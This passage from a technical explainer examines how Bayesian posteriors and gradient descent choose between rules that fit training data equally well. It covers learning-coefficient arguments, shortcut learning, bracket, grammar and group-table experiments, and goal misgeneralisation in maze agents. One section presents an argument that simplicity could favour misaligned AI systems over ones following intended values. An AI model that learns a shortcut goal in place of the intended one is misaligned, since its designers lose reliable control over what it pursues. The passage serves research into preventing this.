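Jin gives an example in which output is ability times circumstances and is again zero on average. Either factor being zero would explain this, and both explanations have λ = 1/2. The multiplicity is 2 where both factors are zero and 1 elsewhere, so the posterior gradually concentrates on the case where both are zero. When the model's noise assumption is correct, the probability that ability exceeds any given positive level is at most a constant times 1/log n. Halving that bound from its value at 10,000 examples would take 100 million examples.

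If λ and m are both equal for the two solutions, only the bounded term is left. The odds then depend on the prior, the constant c in each volume and the particular training sample, and more data does not shift them systematically. This case is the closest match to the original claim about fixed rules.

The prior also matters when λ differs, because it sets the starting point. In the strip and disc example, a prior 100 times denser around B would reduce the odds for A at 10,000 examples from 113 to about 1.1. Returning the odds to 113 would take 10,000 times as much data.

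### Ties between rules that make different mistakes

If two rules have the same expected loss but err on different inputs, chance differences in the data outweigh complexity.

In the earlier example of two rules that are each wrong on a different 1% of inputs, a typical imbalance after a million examples is about 141 cases, which shifts the log odds by about 310 toward one rule or the other. A gap of 1 in λ shifts them by 14.

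Jin proves the general result. The log likelihood ratio between two such rules is a random walk whose typical size grows as √n, while the complexity term grows only as log n. The posterior therefore never settles on either rule and returns to each infinitely often, whatever their values of λ. Complexity decides between rules that agree throughout the training distribution, but it has little influence when the rules make different errors and only their average loss is the same.

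### Near ties

When two solutions have nearly equal loss, the simpler one can outweigh the one that fits slightly better. Suppose solution A has a λ lower than solution B's by 1 and a loss higher by 10⁻⁶. Ignoring the smaller terms, the log odds in favour of A are log n − n · 10⁻⁶.

| Training examples | Effect of the λ gap | Effect of the loss gap | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +9.2 | −0.01 | 9,900 to 1 |
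| 1 million | +13.8 | −1 | 368,000 to 1 |
| 10 million | +16.1 | −10 | 454 to 1 |
| 100 million | +18.4 | −100 | 1 to 3 × 10³⁵ |

More data at first strengthens the preference for the solution that fits worse. The odds in its favor peak at a million examples, and beyond about 16.6 million the better-fitting solution is preferred. With a λ gap of 5, the preference would reverse at about 92 million.

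We can also express a difference in complexity as a number of counterexamples. In the earlier example of rules that disagree on one input in a million, each disagreement multiplied the odds for the intended rule by 99, which adds 4.6 to the log odds. At a million examples, about three such disagreements would offset a λ gap of 1 in the shortcut's favour.

The roughly ten disagreements in 10 million examples contribute 46 in total. That outweighs a λ gap of 1, which contributes 16, but not a gap of 5, which contributes 81. Evidence that is enough to decide between two fixed rules may therefore not be enough to decide between two regions of a network's parameters.

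### Whether simplicity favours the shortcut

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this calculation to argue that Bayesian learning could favour misaligned AI systems. Following human values may require a model to represent many rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A heuristic that gives the right answer on most training inputs could be much simpler. If so, the posterior will favour the heuristic as long as

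n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

Their argument assumes that the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it has the lowest loss of any solution. Enough data will then always favour it, although developers may not have that much. If the shortcut and the intended rule have exactly equal loss and the shortcut has the smaller λ, more data of the same kind only increases the shortcut's advantage. If the shortcut has the lower loss, a smaller λ can favour the intended rule while the dataset is small, but a large enough dataset will favour the shortcut.

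The assumption that the shortcut has the smaller λ is the weak point. A heuristic that ignores edge cases is simpler, but it gets some training examples wrong, so this explanation only works for a near tie. In an exact tie, the shortcut must get every edge case in the training distribution right, so it has to be simpler for some other reason. It might read the answer from a cue such as an object's location in the image, though whether that is simpler depends on the network.

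Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an example from an actual network that shows the opposite. A transformer trained on linear regression problems first approached a solution that generalised, then moved to one that memorised the training problems. The generalising solution had the lower estimated λ.

Jin's paper contains examples of both outcomes. In one, a bank uses a network with a single hidden unit to predict its profit on a loan, but has data only on the two kinds of applicant it lends to. The true average profit is zero for all applicants. The network can fit the data by setting the hidden unit's output weight to zero, which predicts zero profit for everyone. It can also fit the data with a hidden unit that is zero for those two kinds of applicant but predicts profits or losses for others. λ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so the posterior favours the first, which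 is also correct for the applicants the bank turned away.

In another example, an underconfident person makes the best possible decision on each of several projects. She notices that small changes would not improve the results. One explanation is that every decision is exactly right, which requires one condition per project and has a λ of half the number of projects. Another is that her decisions make no difference, which has λ = 1. With three or more projects, the posterior concentrates on the second explanation, even though it is false.

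Jin also shows that if the model can represent the truth and we draw the true parameters at random from the prior, the probability that some other best-fitting solution has a smaller λ than the truth is zero. But designers do not choose the intended rule by drawing network weights at random, so the rules they want may well be among the exceptions, particularly if the network can only represent the structure of those rules with precisely balanced weights.

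The theory links a low λ to good in-distribution predictions. Levine gives the expected excess loss on new data from the same source as approximately λ/n. With n = 10,000 examples, that is 0.00005 for λ = 1/2 and 0.0001 for λ = 1. He adds that the theory doesn't guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that fails elsewhere. The argument for simple misaligned solutions therefore shows that they are possible, but to say how likely they are, we would need to compare λ for the shortcut and the intended rule on the same training data.

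### Limits of the expansion

The expansion holds as n goes to infinity, but at realistic sample sizes the terms it leaves unspecified can dominate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that these terms cancel between the two solutions, but they may not. Under a standard normal prior on each weight, the log of the prior density falls by half the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is 100 higher for the simpler solution, its log prior density is 50 lower. With a λ gap of 1, it would take about 5 × 10²¹ examples to make up the difference.

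The λ that matters in practice can also depend on the sample size. Jin shows that a very small error in a model's assumptions can change which explanation the posterior favors. In his example, the excess loss from violating one condition by an amount x behaves like x⁴ when the model is correct, and like x⁴ + τx² when the model is wrong by an amount τ. For any τ above zero, the squared term dominates once x² is smaller than τ, which increases that solution's λ and can make the posterior favor another solution. The excess loss in that range is around τ² or less, and the posterior reaches it when n is about 1/τ². With τ = 0.001, this takes around a million examples, and until then the posterior behaves much as if the model were correct.

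### Estimating λ by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for some models by using algebraic geometry to simplify the loss near a solution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. Calculating λ is much harder for larger nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ for one class of network, after an earlier formula gave results far from the known values in some cases.

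For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near a trained solution w*. Wang and Murfet describe the standard estimator,

λ̂ = nβ · [average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)].

The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²). The factor β, typically 1/log n, flattens the posterior so the samples spread out, and γ keeps them close to w*. If the loss rises quickly around w*, the samples have a higher average loss and the estimate is larger.

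The strip and disc show why this works. For the strip, the excess loss is w₁², so with γ close to zero, w₁ has a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average excess loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of 1/2. The disc has two such directions, so its estimate is 1. If γ is too large, it keeps the samples too close to the solution and makes the estimate too low. Setting γ to 2nβ, for example, would halve the strip's estimate.

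In a network, the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with random noise added at every step. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that using small batches removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased. It compared the method with a standard sampler on a small network with two hidden layers, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and the results matched. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, for which the true λ is known. Samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter gave the best estimates. For most nonlinear networks the true λ is unknown, so it is difficult to tell whether the sampler has run for long enough.

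Comparing rules with equal loss requires especially accurate estimates of λ, because λ is an exponent in the odds. If two solutions each have a λ of about 500, a 1% error in one estimate shifts it by 5, which changes the calculated odds by a factor of 10³⁰ at a million examples.

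## Which tied rule gradient descent finds

The results on complexity describe Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which ends at a single setting of the parameters. Researchers have found similarities between the two, but they have not shown that both favor the same rule when two rules fit the training data equally well.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a noisy path because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that for SGD to sample from the posterior, this noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every point, and have the right overall size. Real networks generally do not meet these conditions.

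The earlier linear model with two weights does not meet them either. The difference between its weights never changes during training, even with random batches, so a single run never moves along the line of solutions. But if we train many times, drawing new initial weights from the prior each time, the final differences have the same distribution as in the posterior. SGD matches the posterior here only because the initial weights were drawn from the prior.

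In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often training finds a function with that function's Bayesian probability. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated the training a million times from different initial weights. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They recorded how each network labelled 100 test images and treated two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched. About 10³⁰ labellings are possible. To estimate the Bayesian probability of each labelling, they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

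The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the estimated posterior. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers found similar agreement with other optimisers, image datasets and network types.

This is good evidence that SGD and Bayesian learning generalise similarly in-distribution, but weak evidence about ties. A shortcut and an intended rule that tie exactly would label all 100 test images identically, so they would count as one function in the experiment. A factor of ten, though tiny compared with 10³⁰, is also large when only two rules compete. It could turn odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the intended rule into about 3 to 1 against it.

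*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) later found larger differences in small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. It used a method from statistical physics to estimate the test accuracy of a typical network among all that fit the training images. With 30 MNIST images, the typical network scored 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5, and it generally shrank in the paper's other comparisons too. When data are scarce, then, gradient descent has a strong bias of its own among the solutions that fit. The experiments stopped at 600 images, so they do not show whether that bias disappears on large datasets.

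Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training draws samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". They endorse the weaker claim that training ends in a basin with probability proportional to the basin's share of the prior, where a basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to the same low-loss region. Within a basin, SGD may not follow the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a flattened version of the posterior that also depends on which parameters SGD can reach. If so, training might rarely find a rule even if it has most of the posterior weight.

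Wang and Murfet describe the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis. Their experiments give it some support. They used the posterior to design changes to the training data, and these changes also shifted which of two rules SGD learned.

### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

Gradient descent reduces loss, and two rules with perfect accuracy can have different losses. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, the shortcut feature is always twice the label, and the intended feature equals the label. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The margin m is the score times the correct label. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is log(1 + e^(−m)).

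| Weight on the feature used | Loss with the shortcut alone | Loss with the intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |

Both losses go to zero as the weights grow, so the rules tie in the limit. But at any fixed weight, the shortcut has the lower loss, and the intended feature needs twice the weight to match it.

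The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its feature. The shortcut feature is twice as large as the intended one, so each step changes its weight by twice as much. If both weights start at zero, they stay in a ratio of 2 to 1. On a new input where the shortcut feature is −2 and the intended feature is 1, the score is negative, so the model follows the shortcut.

Other starting points eventually lead to the same result. Suppose the weights start at −1 for the shortcut and 2 for the intended feature. At a learning rate of 0.01 (the factor that sets the size of each step), the model gives the intended answer on inputs where the two disagree for about the first 16,000 steps, and the shortcut's answer after that. Under squared error, training would stop at zero loss and preserve part of the initial difference. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing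 in the 2 to 1 direction and the starting point eventually stops mattering. The growth is slow because the margin increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

This is an example of a general theorem that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. As Pakman and colleagues note, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin solution when a linear rule can separate the classes. That solution has the largest margin among weights of the same size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. When this size is 1, the shortcut alone gives a margin of 2, the intended feature alone gives 1, and the 2 to 1 mixture gives about 2.24.

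Which rule gradient descent finds depends on the scale of the features. If we multiply the intended feature by 4, gradient descent puts more weight on it, and the trained model gives the intended answer when the two features disagree, even though the data contain the same information. In a deep network, the early layers determine how large each feature becomes, so a feature that is easy to extract can have the same advantage as one that is large in the input.

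Maximum-margin solutions can rely on shortcuts in less artificial data as well. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, cite an analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), who identified two properties of datasets, geometric and statistical skews, that can lead a maximum-margin classifier to use spurious features. Puli and colleagues (2023) likewise attribute shortcut learning to gradients and cross-entropy in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*

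### Which rule the network learns first

A network can also come to rely on a shortcut because it learns the shortcut sooner. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem from *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the linear feature comes to dominate this way. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The intended rule, exclusive-or, gives +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 otherwise. The third number, which is the linear feature, equals the label except in a share p of the examples, and the others are random. SGD trains both layers of the network at once on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

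The third number predicts the label on its own, so the first few training steps already increase the network's weights on it. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label without the other, so the network has to learn the combination. Early in training, the weights for both rules grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut gets a head start larger by a factor of roughly √d for inputs with d numbers, or about 100 when d is 10,000.

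Once the shortcut classifies most examples by a wide margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the weights for exclusive-or nearly stop growing. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

The theorem covers the strongest correlations, where p shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases, and requires small initial weights, a small learning rate and very large batches. After a number of steps that would be enough to learn exclusive-or without the shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. SGD therefore learns the shortcut in a near tie, even though the intended rule fits slightly better because it is also right about the exceptions. The theorem does not cover what happens if training continues for much longer.

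If p stays fixed as d grows, the intended rule can catch up. The weights on the shortcut stop growing once the loss from the exceptions balances the gain from the other examples. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the weight for exclusive-or then grows at the rate

2p(1 − p) · log((1 − p)/p).

The times in the table come from this formula and show how long the intended feature takes to overtake the shortcut if its weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05.

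| Share of exceptions, p | Growth rate | Steps until the intended feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 250 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 8,100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 4.3 million |

As p approaches zero, the time grows without limit, so longer training does not help in an exact tie. Simulations of full networks show a similar pattern. With enough exceptions, some neurons began to learn exclusive-or around step 500, but a separate group kept the shortcut.

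Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for which feature comes first. They study very wide networks, whose training is easier to analyse because it resembles that of a linear model. If a share α of the examples follows the shortcut, the network learns the shortcut first when

(strength of the shortcut feature) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the intended feature).

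In an exact tie, α is 1, and gradient descent learns the shortcut first whenever it is the stronger feature. If only 95% of examples follow the shortcut, it must be at least 11% stronger than the intended feature to be learned first.

They also trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. The network's outputs converged much faster when it was given only the background than when it was given only the bird. The condition applies to the early stages of training, so it does not by itself determine the final rule.

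### Noise in the data and in the optimiser

Li and colleagues analyse how noise affects the competition between the two rules. They assume that separate parts of the network detect the intended feature and the shortcut, and they model training as an evolutionary game in which each example is a player. An example's strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly strengthens, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread.

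Under the paper's assumptions, the network eventually uses the shortcut on all examples if every training step uses the full dataset. If each step uses a small random batch, it uses the intended rule on all of them. The researchers also prove that, above a certain level, more noise in the data strengthens the bias towards the shortcut. They attribute this to the network starting to memorise the noise, which weakens the signal from the real features while the network still relies more on the shortcut. More noise from the optimiser, for example from smaller batches, weakens the bias.

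One experiment compared full-batch training with training in batches of 128 on coloured MNIST digits, where 90% of the digits in each class had the same colour. Both methods fitted the training data perfectly. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still grouped mainly by colour, whereas after training in batches of 128 they grouped by digit. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. Because this difference is small and comes from in-distribution images, the gradients are the more relevant evidence.

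This does not necessarily conflict with the exclusive-or theorem, where SGD uses batches and still learns the shortcut. That theorem requires batches so large that they add little noise, and the examples that contradict its shortcut become vanishingly rare. In the coloured digits, one example in ten contradicts the shortcut.

Optimiser noise probably helps much less in an exact tie. In the linear example with features of size 2 and 1, every batch moves the weights in the same 2 to 1 direction, so smaller batches cannot change which rule the model learns.

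The same limit may apply to large learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues found that these reduced reliance on shortcuts across a range of datasets, models and optimisers. One dataset was a version of the star and moon task in which 10% of training images broke the link between shape and location. The researchers attribute the benefit to examples that contradict the shortcut, which a network trained at a high learning rate misclassifies very confidently, but an exact tie has no such examples.

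### How initial weights change the result

Initial weights can affect more than how a model divides its weight between two given features, because they can also determine which features it has to work with. The random-feature model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which came up earlier as an example of ambiguity that survives in large datasets, isolates this effect. Its predictor is

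f(x) = θ · σ(Wx),

where W is the matrix of fixed first-layer weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function and θ is the list of trained output weights. The correct answer is a linear function of the input.

With more neurons than examples, many choices of θ fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. Only W and the training data are random, so any difference between two networks trained on the same data must come from W.

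D'Amour and colleagues show that the outputs of two large networks with different draws of W are about as weakly correlated as their shared in-distribution risk allows. A small shift can therefore triple one network's risk while barely changing the other's. The shift is a fixed vector, chosen using the first network's W and added to every test input. Simulations with 80 input features matched these calculations.

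Every network trained this way is vulnerable to a shift in some direction, but the direction depends on W. A shifted test set that reveals one network's weakness may therefore not reveal another's. The researchers chose the shift to do as much damage as possible, so the threefold increase does not show how much such networks would typically differ on naturally occurring data.

### Systematic preferences and arbitrary choices

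In every run of the random-feature model, gradient descent finds the smallest output weights that fit the training data. But the function those weights produce depends on W, which differs between seeds, so each seed gives a different function.

Initial weights can also determine whether a shared preference prevails at all. Take the features of size 2 and 1 again, but train with squared error so that training stops when the predictions are exactly right. From a start at zero, gradient descent ends with a weight of 0.4 on the shortcut and 0.2 on the intended feature, and the model gives the shortcut's answer when the two disagree. A start far enough from zero can reverse this. If both initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, its standard deviation determines how many seeds lead to the intended answer:

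| Standard deviation of the initial weights | Seeds that lead to the intended answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 37% |

When the initial weights are small, the model learns the shortcut with practically every seed, so the preference is systematic. When they are large, the rule it learns depends mostly on the seed. The data and the loss function are the same in every row.

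The epidemic model also has both arbitrary and systematic influences. Each forecast depends on an arbitrary draw of the starting value for the infectious period, but the choice of distribution for that draw affects every run. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing this distribution changed the whole range of forecasts. Similarly, all seeds share the network's depth, its weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and any pretrained weights, so any preferences these produce are systematic.

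Retraining with new seeds reveals only the part of the choice that varies by seed, so it cannot distinguish a systematic preference between tied rules from a structural conflict. Changing something that all the runs share can help distinguish them. In the example with small initial weights, multiplying the intended feature by 4 makes almost every seed give the intended answer. If the shortcut fitted better and the loss had a single minimum, rescaling the feature would not change the best predictor, and fully trained models would still use the shortcut.

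## Experiments built so that two rules fit the training data equally well

With ordinary data, it is hard to tell which of the rules that fit the data a network has learned, because nobody has a full list of them. Several research groups have therefore built small tasks with two known rules that agree on every training example. They train many networks on the same task and then test them on inputs where the rules disagree.

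### Counting brackets or checking how they nest

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

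| String | Equal counts? | Properly nested? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Yes | Yes | Training, with the label "true" |
| (()))) | No | No | Training, with the label "false" |
|)(() | Yes | No | Stress test |

The training set contained 200,000 different strings, half of which satisfied both rules and half neither. It left out strings that have equal counts but do not nest, although these make up 91% of the 184,756 strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets. The researchers kept 1,000 such strings for a stress test. A network that counts brackets labels all of them true, and one that checks nesting labels all of them false, so the share labelled false indicates which rule a network follows.

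The researchers trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the weight decay (three levels). Attention heads are components that combine information from different positions in the string. They trained each combination 15 times, pairing each of five sets of initial weights with each of three orderings of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out strings.

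The researchers grouped the models by their answers on the stress test and found a cluster for counting, a cluster for nesting and a small third cluster that they had not planned. The 18 models in the third cluster labelled a test string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. About 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55%.

The models cannot have relied on the first bracket alone for ordinary strings, since that rule mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that reliance on the first bracket is left over from early training, and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar strings. The models' answers also fit a single combined rule, which labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. Every true training string meets both conditions,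 and every false one has unequal numbers. The combined rule therefore fits the training data as well as the counting and nesting rules do, so at least three rules are tied on this task.

Depth had a large effect on which rule the models learned. There were 90 models at each depth.

| Layers | Models that labelled none of the test strings false | Models that labelled at least 90% false |
|---|---|---|
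| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

One-layer models learned only to count or to follow the first bracket. Two-layer models tended towards the nesting rule, and three-layer models varied the most. Only three of the 270 models followed the nesting rule on every test string. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers, but nesting more common in models with two. All 18 models in the third cluster had one layer and no weight decay.

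Researchers often describe weight decay as a preference for simpler solutions. If one of the two rules were simpler for every network, weight decay should favour it at every depth. The one-layer models provide little evidence on this because they never learned nesting, but the reversal between two and three layers is hard to reconcile with any single ranking of the rules by simplicity. It suggests that a rule's simplicity depends on the network that represents it. The LLC is consistent with this, since it can change with the architecture, though weight decay penalises the size of the weights and not the LLC. Wang and Murfet, who used this task to test their changes to the training data, treat counting and nesting as solutions with equal loss and different LLCs.

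The seed also mattered. With all other settings fixed, changing the initial weights or the order of the data often moved the stress-test score by 10 percentage points or more, and by over 90 points in the most extreme case. The two had about equal influence.

LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, varied much less. All of them scored above 60% on the stress test, so none followed the counting rule. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* also reports that LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule in a task of this kind, while transformers varied. This may be because a network that reads from left to right can keep a running count and detect when it drops below zero.

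The result also depends on when training stops. Models could settle on counting as soon as they had learned the training strings, but settling on nesting often took much longer. Only 53% of the transformers settled at all, meaning their stress-test score stayed below 20% or above 80% for almost all of the remaining training.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues found a similar division in a language task. The model turns an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The shortcut is to move the first auxiliary, and the intended rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause.

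The task is to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The intended rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, while the shortcut moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the intended rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Training used only questions of the first type, which fit both rules equally well.

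The researchers analysed 79 transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that differed essentially only in their random seeds. All 79 were perfect on ordinary held-out sentences. On sentences that distinguish the rules, one cluster of models mostly followed the shortcut and another mostly followed the intended rule. In both the bracket task and this one, attention patterns on ordinary inputs helped predict which rule a model would follow.

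Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied what makes a model learn one of these rules rather than the other. Their models also had to copy statements unchanged. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing", while others had clauses only at the end. Copying a statement is correct whichever rule governs questions, so both question rules still fit the training data equally well.

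The copied statements still affected which rule the models learned. When these statements had clauses only at the end, or when there was no copying at all, none of the models trained from the 50 seeds learned the intended rule. When every copied statement had a clause in the middle, the models strongly favoured the intended rule. The researchers argue that such sentences are hard to predict from nearby words, so it helps the model to represent their grammatical structure. That representation presumably makes the intended question rule easier to learn. Data that do not distinguish between two rules can therefore still affect which one a network learns, by changing what else it has to learn.

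Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of copied statement in different proportions and measured each run's accuracy on the distinguishing sentences every 2,000 steps. In some runs this accuracy settled, always at 0% or 100%. In the others it kept swinging up and down and ended in between, even though accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. An intermediate score at the end of training may therefore come from a network that is still switching between rules.

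The same researchers found a comparable effect when models had to put a verb into the present tense. The shortcut makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the intended rule makes it agree with the subject. In the training sentences, both nouns were singular or both were plural, so the two rules gave the same verb. When 5% of the sentences had a clause in the middle, models trained from most seeds did worse than chance on test sentences without one. As that share rose to 50%, models from most seeds came to follow the intended rule on both kinds of sentence. This change came from the mixture of training sentences, since none of them contradicted the shortcut.

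### Multiplication tables that two groups share

Another experiment used mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, and its multiplication table lists all the results. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two elements and output their product. They chose two groups of the same size, matched up their elements, and trained the networks only on pairs whose product was the same in both tables.

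In one pair of groups, each group had 120 elements. S5 contains every way of reordering five objects. A5×Z/2Z combines the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps with a separate on-off switch. S5 can also be written as an even reordering plus a switch, but when two elements are multiplied, the first element's switch, if on, exchanges the labels of two objects in the second element's reordering.

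The two tables therefore agree whenever the first element's switch is off. They also agree in a tenth of the other cases, where exchanging the labels makes no difference. In total they share 7,920 of 14,400 products, or 55%. The researchers trained on all the shared products and repeated the training with many sets of initial weights. They did the same with a smaller pair, S4 and A4×Z/2Z, whose tables share 336 of 576 products.

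| Groups | Runs | Learned the S group | Learned the A group | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5×Z/2Z | 100 | About 4% | About 6% | About 90% |
| S4 and A4×Z/2Z | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

The 100 runs on the larger pair are too few to show whether networks learn one group more often than the other. In the smaller pair, they clearly learned S4 more often, by 13 to 1 among the runs that learned either group. But most networks in both experiments got every shared product right and filled in the rest of the table in a way that matched neither group. Those remaining answers varied from run to run and were generally not a simple mixture of the two groups.

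In another pair, one group was commutative, meaning that the order of the two elements never matters, and the tables shared 75% of their products. The networks learned only the commutative group. The researchers could not find a measure of a group's own complexity that always predicted which group the networks would learn more often, although it seems natural to call the commutative one simpler.

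They also estimated the LLC of each trained network in the 10,000 runs. Networks that learned S4, the more common outcome, tended to have a lower LLC than those that learned A4×Z/2Z, as the theory predicts. Networks that learned neither group tended to have a higher LLC than both, but many of them had a low LLC, possibly because they learned simple rules that correspond to neither group.

However, the training loss at the end of each run was strongly correlated with the LLC, and networks that learned S4 also had a lower loss. The two rules tie in accuracy, but some networks had reduced the loss further than others when training stopped. The theory's prediction assumes equal loss, so the preference for S4 could come from the LLC, the loss or both. Networks that learned S4 also had somewhat smaller weights, which is a third possible explanation.

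The strength of the preference does not clearly support the theory either. If we consider only the log n term, then with 336 training examples an LLC gap of 0.44 would produce odds of 13 to 1, and a gap of 5 would produce odds of about 4 trillion to 1. The LLC estimates for these small networks were in the tens, so a gap large enough to see in them would normally predict a far stronger preference than the experiment found. Either the remaining terms offset most of the log n term's effect at such a small sample size, or gradient descent does not follow the posterior closely here.

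The LLC did track learning over time. In the runs on the larger pair, it fell sharply whenever a network learned one of the groups, at the same time as accuracy rose on the rest of that group's table. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also reports that changes in the LLC follow the onset of generalisation. Among networks that learned neither group, the LLC sometimes fell and sometimes stayed high.

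### When a run becomes committed to a rule

Every training step in the group experiment used the full dataset, so the initial weights completely determined which group a network learned. But a small change to the weights during training might still have changed the outcome. To find out when the outcome was settled, the researchers added a little random noise to a network's weights at various points in training and continued training from each point. If the network then learned a different group, the outcome was not yet settled at that point.

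The networks became committed to one group some time after training began, but well before a test of their answers on the rest of the table would have shown which one. One run moved briefly towards A5×Z/2Z around step 600, when it was also more sensitive to noise, and then returned to S5.

Once a network had learned one of the groups from the shared products, its answers stopped changing. To test whether any network that implements a group would be equally stable, the researchers trained networks on a random sample from the whole S5 table, which reliably taught them S5, and then continued training on only the products shared with A5×Z/2Z. About 7% of these networks partly lost S5, although they still got every shared product right. A few later learned it again. When the researchers swapped the two groups, 8% of the networks lost A5×Z/2Z.

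The likely reason is that the new training data no longer corrected mistakes on the other 45% of the table. Training continued to adjust the weights to improve the shared products, and some of those weights also affected the other entries. The networks that lost the rule had started from different weights than those that kept it, so a rule's stability seems to depend on how a network implements it as well as on the rule itself.

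### Agents that could follow colour or shape

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does instead of giving it correct answers. Two goals fit the training data equally well if pursuing either one earns the same reward there. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, which suggested it had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this test. The agent saw a shrunken version of the image, in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

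The researchers built a simpler version, with small mazes, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. For most settings, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, and they tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

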